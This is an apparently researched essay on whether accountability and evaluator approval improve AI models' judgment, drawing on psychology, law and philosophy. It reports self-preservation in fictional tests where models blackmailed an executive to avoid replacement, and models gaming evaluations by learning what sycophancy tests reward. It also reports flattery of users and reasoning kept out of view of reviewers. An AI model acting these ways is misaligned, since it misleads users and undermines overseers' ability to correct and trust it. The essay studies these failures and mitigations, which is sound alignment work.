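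It is also harder for reviewers to hold a model accountable for how it reached an answer when it writes out less of its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

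In a debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. Each reviews the other's argument as an opponent and gains by exposing what it leaves out. In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because more persuasive models might have been better at misleading people.

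In that experiment the debaters could quote from the story, and the judges had little reason to prefer one answer over another. Neither is true of a debate about capital punishment. An opponent makes it harder to hide a weak argument from the judge, but if both debaters know that the judge is a liberal, each can still present its side in liberal terms.

The remaining option is an audience whose members disagree with one another. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues described a system trained to write statements that people with different political opinions could all endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. This shows that a model can be trained to satisfy a mixed audience, but because success was measured by participants' approval, it doesn't show that the mixed audience improved the model's reasoning.

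### Rewarding models for not agreeing

Where developers have correct answers, they can encourage accuracy by rewarding a model for calibrated confidence, which worked well in the experiment by Damani and colleagues. They can also train it on examples written so that the user's opinion gives no clue to the answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that this training made models less likely to repeat a user's opinion on questions without a correct answer, and stopped them from agreeing with plainly wrong sums.

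The training worked best when the researchers first removed claims that the model couldn't judge for itself. This is probably because a model can learn to prefer the truth to the user's opinion only if it can tell which answer is true. Otherwise, the right answers in the training examples seem random.

After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI took a more direct approach by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward when training GPT-5. In early tests with real users in 2025, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. However, the score measures what OpenAI's evaluation counts as sycophancy, so a model trained on it can learn to satisfy that evaluation, much as it can learn to match a person's views.

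### How an unknown audience becomes predictable

Tetlock's students expected to meet their unknown audience once, while evaluators score a model's answers repeatedly during training. The example of evaluators with a shared leaning showed that hiding their individual opinions doesn't hide that leaning.

Choosing evaluators who disagree removes the advantage of taking one side, but it can create an advantage for taking neither. Suppose the intelligence analyst has to estimate the chance that a country is building a nuclear weapon. Half of her possible reviewers think it is 90% and half think it is 10%. She doesn't know which kind she will get, and each reviewer marks her down by the squared distance between her estimate *p* and their own. Her expected penalty is

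½(*p* − 0.9)² + ½(*p* − 0.1)² = (*p* − 0.5)² + 0.16.

She does best by saying 50%, whatever her evidence. If the evidence supports 80%, saying 80% instead of 50% raises her expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.25. An analyst who faced such reviewers every week would learn to say 50%, and training would move a model the same way. The model's answers would look balanced, but they would only reflect the midpoint between the views of two groups of evaluators.

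The result depends on reviewers penalizing large disagreements disproportionately. If each penalty simply equaled the distance between her estimate and the reviewer's, every estimate between 10% and 90% would receive an average penalty of 0.4, and she would have no reason to move toward the middle. Real evaluators may behave either way. To find out which, a developer could check whether a model's answers stay near the middle on questions where the evidence strongly favors one side.

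Tests for sycophancy have the same weakness when developers train models to pass them. Bhalla and Gligorić warn that models tuned to do well on their measure might learn to hedge or always disagree. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) shows that such tuning can now happen quickly. Claude, working autonomously, found training methods that improved other models' scores on public tests for each of ten kinds of misbehavior, without making the models less capable. Anthropic acknowledges that such tests only approximate real-world misbehavior, and it did not check whether the improvements survived long training on other tasks.

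Changing evaluators often and keeping some tests out of training would make it harder for a model to learn its evaluators' views. Neither would hide those views permanently, because a developer who repeatedly picks the model that scores best on one of those tests is also selecting for whatever the test rewards.

### Relying on reasons and character

An honest person answers honestly even when they know their audience's views. If a model learned why it should tell people unwelcome truths, its answers might depend less on who is listening, and developers wouldn't have to anticipate every kind of pressure. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now describe their aims partly in these terms.

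Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It also says that Claude's sense of security shouldn't depend on approval or on never making mistakes, and that Claude should own its mistakes without excessive anxiety. This addresses one motive behind defensive bolstering in people, the wish to keep others' respect.

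OpenAI updated its Model Spec in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticizing a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" for failing in situations that nobody fully anticipated. OpenAI also warns against the opposite fault of privately deciding what someone really wants. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes honesty as including being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". OpenAI also asks the model to support the correction of mistakes and to flag evidence that something is wrong with its own behavior.

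Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as more focused on character. The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI also says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Both documents describe what a company is aiming for, and only experiments can show whether training achieves it.

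#### Practicing the test or learning the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed experiments. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas like the one in which models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong in an average of 22% of trials across three such tests.

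The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI resisted the temptation, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. Choosing the examples by their scores from the model Anthropic used to predict human preferences worked even worse, probably because that model was bad at evaluating such situations. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

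They then tried training examples that were less like the test. In these, a person faced the dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the AI gave advice. This brought the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the training text. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had drafted each answer and then rewritten it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

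The more important difference appeared in a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Once a model had practiced on dilemmas like those in the test, a low test score was little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

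Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behaved well. In some stories, the characters handled self-criticism or stayed calm in difficult conversations. Training on both the documents and the stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, so they had not fully adopted the character they could describe.

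#### How far the lessons carry

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. It compared a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI with one trained on documents about badly behaved AI, and their scores were not substantially different on realistic tests of chat and autonomous work. OpenAI's documents and later training differed from Anthropic's, so both results can be right, but the method evidently doesn't always work.

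Explaining the values behind a rule can also fail to help. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on several kinds of constitution. Before this training, 1.0% of the model's answers to a set of test questions were subtly misaligned. That rose to 32.5% after training on bare rules and 40.5% after training on rules grounded in values. These figures probably overstate the harm, because they include answers flagged only as politically sensitive and none of the models gave egregiously bad answers. But they provide no evidence that grounding the rules in values protected the model.

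In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's company had published the most promising results seven months earlier. The advice experiments show that some lessons carry over to very different situations, but developers can't yet reliably predict which ones will.

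The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues also measured blackmail, sabotage and similar misconduct, but a model that refuses to blackmail anyone can still flatter a user about a weak business plan. Researchers could test sycophancy more directly by training one copy of a model to resist users' wrong opinions and another to advise people on when to tell a friend or employer something unwelcome. They could then ask both copies to judge audit estimates and family quarrels that neither had seen in training, and compare how much their judgments moved when only the user's opinion changed.

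## The argument from human accountability to AI, premise by premise

Developers wouldn't need to hide opinions from a model, or teach it reasons, if approval and penalties reliably improved its judgment. Research on people gives one ground for doubting that they do, especially on moral questions. The argument from people to AI has four premises:

1. In people, accountability improves judgment only under narrow conditions.
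2. The stakes we can give an AI model come from evaluators whose views it can learn.
3. AI models respond to such stakes as people do, in the respects that matter.
4. Moral questions offer little independent check on conformity.

Giving AI models these stakes would therefore tend to worsen their moral judgment.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to advise doctors on which patient should get the last intensive-care bed. Senior staff rate the advice of several versions, and the hospital keeps the one they rate highest. Anyone who accepts the four premises should expect that version to repeat the senior staff's opinions, including the mistaken ones.

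### Are the conditions really narrow?

A critic can point to many benefits of accountability and argue that "narrow" seems too strong if several different arrangements work. Besides better calibration and more modest self-assessment, Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability made people take evidence against their own hypothesis more seriously and judge more accurately how things around them vary together. The tournament forecasters who were accountable for their accuracy also did well, under a standard they knew in advance.

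But researchers usually had to create those arrangements, and ordinary workplaces often lack them. The advertising staff in *Do the Right Thing* gradually adopted the kind of reasoning their superiors respected. Tetlock and Mellers also cite research in which accountability made people more susceptible to plausible but wrong arguments, a serious weakness in anyone who gives moral advice. So a milder form of the premise holds, which is that accountability often fails to improve judgment unless someone designs it carefully. The hospital has not done this, since its senior staff have known views and rate only the conclusions.

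### Do the stakes have to come from evaluators?

Developers can score a model against facts instead of opinions. For the hospital, they could check the model's predictions of which patients will survive this way, but not how much the order of arrival should count. The raters' opinions, including any leaning they share, would still decide that part of the score.

Judgments can affect even the outcomes used to check them. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a group that does not support the Taliban until harsh military measures against the group lead it to do so. An analyst who had wrongly called the group pro-Taliban would then look right. If a model predicts that older patients will do badly and doctors give them less care as a result, the survival figures will seem to confirm the prediction. The second premise is therefore strong for moral questions and weaker for factual ones, though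 some factual scores are less independent than they look.

### Do models respond as people do?

Wang's audit experiment gives the best reason to doubt the third premise. A hint about a promotion or a job made models yield less, whereas most research finds that career incentives make human auditors more likely to side with the client. In an earlier experiment that Wang cites, human staff auditors approved a higher balance for a misstated account when a partner instructed them to, but a peer's advice had no significant effect. The leading models responded almost as much to a peer as to a partner when either asked for a higher estimate. However, strong competition for advancement has also made some human auditors stricter with an important client.

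Models are also changing quickly, so the third premise might turn out to apply only to models that companies no longer sell. Wang cites a test of 22 models in which advanced ones accepted a false claim stated with authority on at most 11% of questions, compared with 80% for an older model.

Models and people may reach similar outcomes through different processes. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), models making decisions in pairs moved toward their partners about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment seen between two people. How responsible the models said they were was only weakly related to how much they had compromised, so a model's own account is a poor test of whether pressure influenced it.

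In support of the argument, five of the eight models tested by So and Imas cut more spending when the cut would earn their boss a bonus. A stronger defense doesn't depend on such cases. If the hospital's senior staff prefer advice that agrees with them, choosing the highest-rated version of the model will favor agreement, whether or not the model wants approval or notices a hint about a promotion.

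This reply preserves the conclusion, but Tetlock's students are no longer evidence for it. If selection is enough to produce conformity, someone could reach the same conclusion from how training works alone. The human research would still suggest what to look for, but its advice to hide the audience's views becomes harder to apply, because selection doesn't work through the expectation of being questioned.

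### Can anything else check a moral judgment?

People can test moral judgments without an answer key by swapping the two sides of a dispute to see whether the verdict changes, correcting the facts, or asking the people affected what the adviser has overlooked. If the hospital's model favors a patient only when the doctor describes that patient first, people can see that something is wrong without a theory of justice.

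These checks miss errors that are consistent and widely shared. A model that always put younger patients first would pass the order-swapping test, and senior staff who shared that preference would not object. Interviewing older patients might reveal the problem, but somebody would still have to decide whether their complaint was justified.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, the eighteenth-century economist and philosopher Adam Smith argued that people depend more on approval where proof is unavailable. Mathematicians can be sure of a proof, he wrote, and so don't much mind public neglect, while poets can rarely be sure a poem is good. He thought this was why poets formed factions to win praise and damage their rivals. His evidence was a handful of anecdotes, including one about the tranquility of Isaac Newton, who in fact quarreled bitterly with Leibniz over who had invented calculus.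 The experiment by Yang and colleagues gives firmer support, because models adopted the user's answer far more often on personal choices than on simple facts.

### What if the evaluators know better?

The four premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because conformity makes a judge worse only if the audience is no wiser than the judge. Suppose the hospital's model would be right about 70% of cases by itself and the senior staff are right about 80%. A model that learned to copy the staff would improve to 80%. (Someone who doubts that there are moral truths can read "right" as "what people would still accept after informed reflection".)

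The doctor would still lose something. If the model and a senior colleague make unrelated mistakes when choosing between two patients, they agree in

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

of cases, and when they agree they are right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the colleague is right only 63% of the time, so the doctor knows that the case needs more discussion. A model that copies the staff agrees with the colleague every time, and the doctor can no longer tell the safe cases from the doubtful ones. The model has become more accurate and less useful. It may even do harm if the doctor mistakes its agreement for a second opinion.

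### A judge with nothing to lose

The case for giving AI models stakes starts from a different worry, that a judge who never suffers for mistakes has no reason to avoid them. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013), Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and the philosopher Constantine Sandis argued that anyone whose actions could harm others should risk some harm too. Their favorite example is a law of the Babylonian king Hammurabi, under which a builder was put to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows better than any inspector where he has cut corners, so the law gives the person with the best information a reason to use it. Taleb and Sandis accept money damages in place of death, and they would also have forecasters reveal their own investments instead of their opinions.

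Their mathematics concerns people who share in gains but not in losses. Suppose a fund manager receives 10% of the profit in each good year, pays nothing in a bad year, and loses her job after the first bad one. If *F* is the chance of a good year and *G* is the profit in a good year, she can expect a total bonus of

0.1 × *G* × *F*/(1 − *F*),

where *F*/(1 − *F*) is the average number of good years before the first bad one. The table compares two strategies with invented figures.

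| | Ordinary strategy | Hidden-risk strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Good year | 60% chance of gaining $3 million | 95% chance of gaining $2 million |
| Bad year | 40% chance of losing $1 million | 5% chance of losing $60 million |
| Average result for investors | Gain of $1.4 million a year | Loss of $1.1 million a year |
| Good years before the first bad one | 1.5 | 19 |
| Manager's expected bonus | $450,000 | $3.8 million |

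Suppose a fund manager earns eight times as much from a strategy that loses her investors' money as she would from the alternative. If she also had to pay 10% of the losses, she would avoid the losing strategy. A model trained on ratings that users give right after reading its advice is in a similar position, because the ratings come before any disaster the advice might cause. Taleb and Sandis would have good reason to object to such ratings, whether or not the model feels anything.

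They add that stakes filter people as well as deter them. Bad drivers, for example, eventually crash and leave the road. Suppose that, of 100 forecasters, half are right 80% of the time and the other half guess and are right 50% of the time. If one mistake puts a forecaster out of business, about 16 of the good ones and two of the guessers will be left after five forecasts, so the group's average accuracy rises even though nobody has learned anything.

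Developers apply a filter like this whenever they discard a model that performs badly. But a filter removes only the failures it can detect. The hospital's filter detects disagreement with senior staff, so it would remove a model that was right when they were wrong. Filters are also slow to catch the rare disasters that most concern Taleb and Sandis. The manager with the hidden-risk strategy, for example, has a 60% chance of surviving ten years.

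Taleb and Sandis call skin in the game necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They concede that investing heavily in their own companies can lead overconfident chief executives to take more risk. Skin in the game may not always be necessary either. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that central banks manage the trade-off between inflation and unemployment better when they are more independent of politicians. Central bankers still have reputations to protect, so this evidence doesn't show how well judges with nothing to lose would do. But it suggests that protecting a judge from people who want a particular answer can help more than giving those people power to punish her.

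### Can something that feels nothing judge well?

The philosopher Carissa Véliz sees a deeper problem with algorithms than the lack of penalties. In *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021), she argues that a moral agent must act for moral reasons, that acting for a reason requires caring about something, and that caring requires the capacity to feel. If a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, the stranger's aching arms are not, in her view, a reason for the robot, which does not know what aching arms feel like and is only following an instruction.

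She therefore rejects punishing the robot, the remedy that Taleb and Sandis's argument might suggest. It would be "mere staging", because nobody can punish something that values nothing. Worse, it would distract attention from the people who built and used the robot. On her account, those people should be the ones with something to lose.

Véliz's main conclusion is about responsibility, which is separate from accuracy. A thermometer measures a child's fever better than a worried parent's hand, though it feels no concern. But she also makes an argument about accuracy. Someone deciding what to do imagines the harm she might cause and flinches at it, so feeling works as a kind of laboratory for testing actions. An algorithm has no feelings, so it can only follow substitutes for morality. One programmed never to make people cry would not vaccinate children, and each exception its programmers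 added would leave other cases uncovered.

That accurately describes a program that follows a list of rules. Language models can now weigh considerations nobody listed, and training them on ethical advice to other people has improved their conduct in very different situations. Véliz could answer that a model that gives the right verdict still doesn't understand it. That may be true, but then better verdicts can't settle the dispute, and a patient who needs sound advice may not care whether the model understands it.

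She also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments fluently yet lack guilt and sympathy. They show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good conduct, but they are weaker evidence about judgment, because a person may know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Feeling also has biases. Véliz notes that we empathize more easily with experiences close to our own, so a doctor who draws on her own feelings may understand patients who resemble her more clearly than others.

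### Caring about the answer and getting it right

A judge who doesn't care at all might toss a coin, so people need to care somewhat to do the work, but it also matters what they care about. A doctor whose brother needs the last bed cares intensely about who gets it and should not make the decision. Courts remove judges who own shares in a company whose case they are hearing, even though those judges have a lot to lose.

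A calculation separates a stake in being accurate from a stake in the answer. Suppose the intelligence analyst pays a penalty of *k*(*p* − *x*)² on her estimate *p*, but a higher estimate also brings her office a larger budget, which is worth *gp* to her. If her real belief is *q*, she does best by reporting

*p* = *q* + *g*/(2*k*),

up to a maximum of 100%. With *k* at $1,000 and *g* at $200, she will report 70% when she believes 60%. If both stakes become ten times larger, she will still report 70%. Making a judgment more important doesn't remove a bias unless the stake in accuracy grows faster than the stake in the answer. On a moral question there is usually no *x* to compare her estimate with, so nobody can impose the penalty for inaccuracy, while the gain from a welcome answer remains.

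Concern also can't supply missing knowledge, as the card problem in Nairobi showed. An operator can make a model more careful just by giving it more room to reason.

### A reason of the wrong kind

A sanction might produce the right verdict for the wrong reason. If the hospital fines a doctor $1,000 for choosing the young mother, the fine gives the doctor a reason to choose the older man but no evidence that he has the better claim to the bed. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related distinction about law. In his example, given in INFLIBNET's *The Philosophy of HLA Hart*, a bank robber's threat may oblige a cashier to hand over the money but doesn't give her an obligation to do so.

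Hart was arguing against John Austin, who had treated laws as threats backed by sanctions. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* explains that a theory like Austin's describes the "bad man", who asks only what will happen to him if he disobeys. He feels free to break the law when he can't be caught. The theory leaves out the "puzzled man", who will do what the law requires once somebody tells him what that is. The puzzled man takes what Hart called the internal point of view, treating a legal rule as a standard for his own conduct and as grounds for criticizing others.

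Hart's position leaves more room for incentives than this contrast suggests. According to Shapiro, people can accept a rule out of tradition or long-term self-interest, and a judge might apply the law just to collect her salary. Her salary does no harm as long as it doesn't depend on her verdicts. In a passage that Kanowitz quotes, Hart also thought it plausible that a legal system must have sanctions for some of its rules. *Was Austin Right after All?* questions whether Hart defeated Austin as completely as most legal philosophers believe.

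A sanction can also lead someone to good reasons indirectly. If the hospital fines doctors for not reading both patients' records, the fine itself isn't evidence about who should get the bed, but it gives doctors a reason to read the records, which are. The objection therefore applies mainly to penalties for reaching a particular conclusion, and much less to penalties for failing to investigate.

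Whether a model could take the internal point of view is harder to say. It can follow a rule, criticize those who break it and use words like "ought", which covers most of the signs Shapiro lists. But he also requires an intention to conform, which distinguishes accepting a rule from having a habit. Someone who habitually says "um", for example, doesn't intend to conform to a rule of saying it. Comparing a model's answers to prompts that do and don't suggest someone is checking could reveal a bad man, but it couldn't distinguish a puzzled man from a very reliable habit.

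### An audience that flattery can't win

Smith thought that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. He wrote that praise for something we didn't do gives little satisfaction because it really belongs to another person. Smith held that we judge our own conduct by the same principle we use for other people's. To find out whether we deserve praise, we imagine how an impartial and well-informed spectator would see us. Flattering this spectator is pointless because he knows our motives. Smith compared seeking undeserved approval to bribing the judges in a lawsuit, where the briber may win the case but can't take the verdict as assurance that he was in the right.

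The spectator looks much like an imagined version of the ideal audience from Tetlock's research. He is well informed, wants the truth, cares about how we reached a decision, and has a legitimate claim to an explanation. Lerner and Tetlock recommend treating thought as "a process of internalized dialogue", and preemptive self-criticism is such a dialogue with an audience we expect to face later.

The comparison fails first because we know the spectator's standard, whereas Tetlock's students criticized their own reasoning because they couldn't tell what their audience believed. We know the spectator's standard because we apply it to everybody else, but we can meet it only by deserving approval, which makes it more like the accuracy standard in the forecasting tournament. Unlike the students who learned their partner's politics, a person who answers to the spectator should also give the same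 verdict whether or not she knows her boss's opinion.

A real stranger can also raise an objection we have never thought of, while the imagined spectator knows only what we know. We learn to imagine him by looking at ourselves through other people's eyes, so if we grow up among people who all share a prejudice, we may give him that prejudice too. An AI model that learned its standards entirely from ratings would have a purer form of this problem. Its spectator, if it had one, would consist of its evaluators' preferences, so satisfying the spectator would be the same as pleasing the evaluators.

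Smith admitted that even a good person's spectator isn't fully independent. He wrote that when everyone around us condemns us loudly, the judge within gives his opinion in our favor "with fear and hesitation". The small Gemma model that Kumaran and colleagues tested behaved somewhat like this, losing far more confidence than it should have when another model disagreed. Smith's remedy for an innocent person whom everyone condemns was to appeal to God, who can't be deceived.
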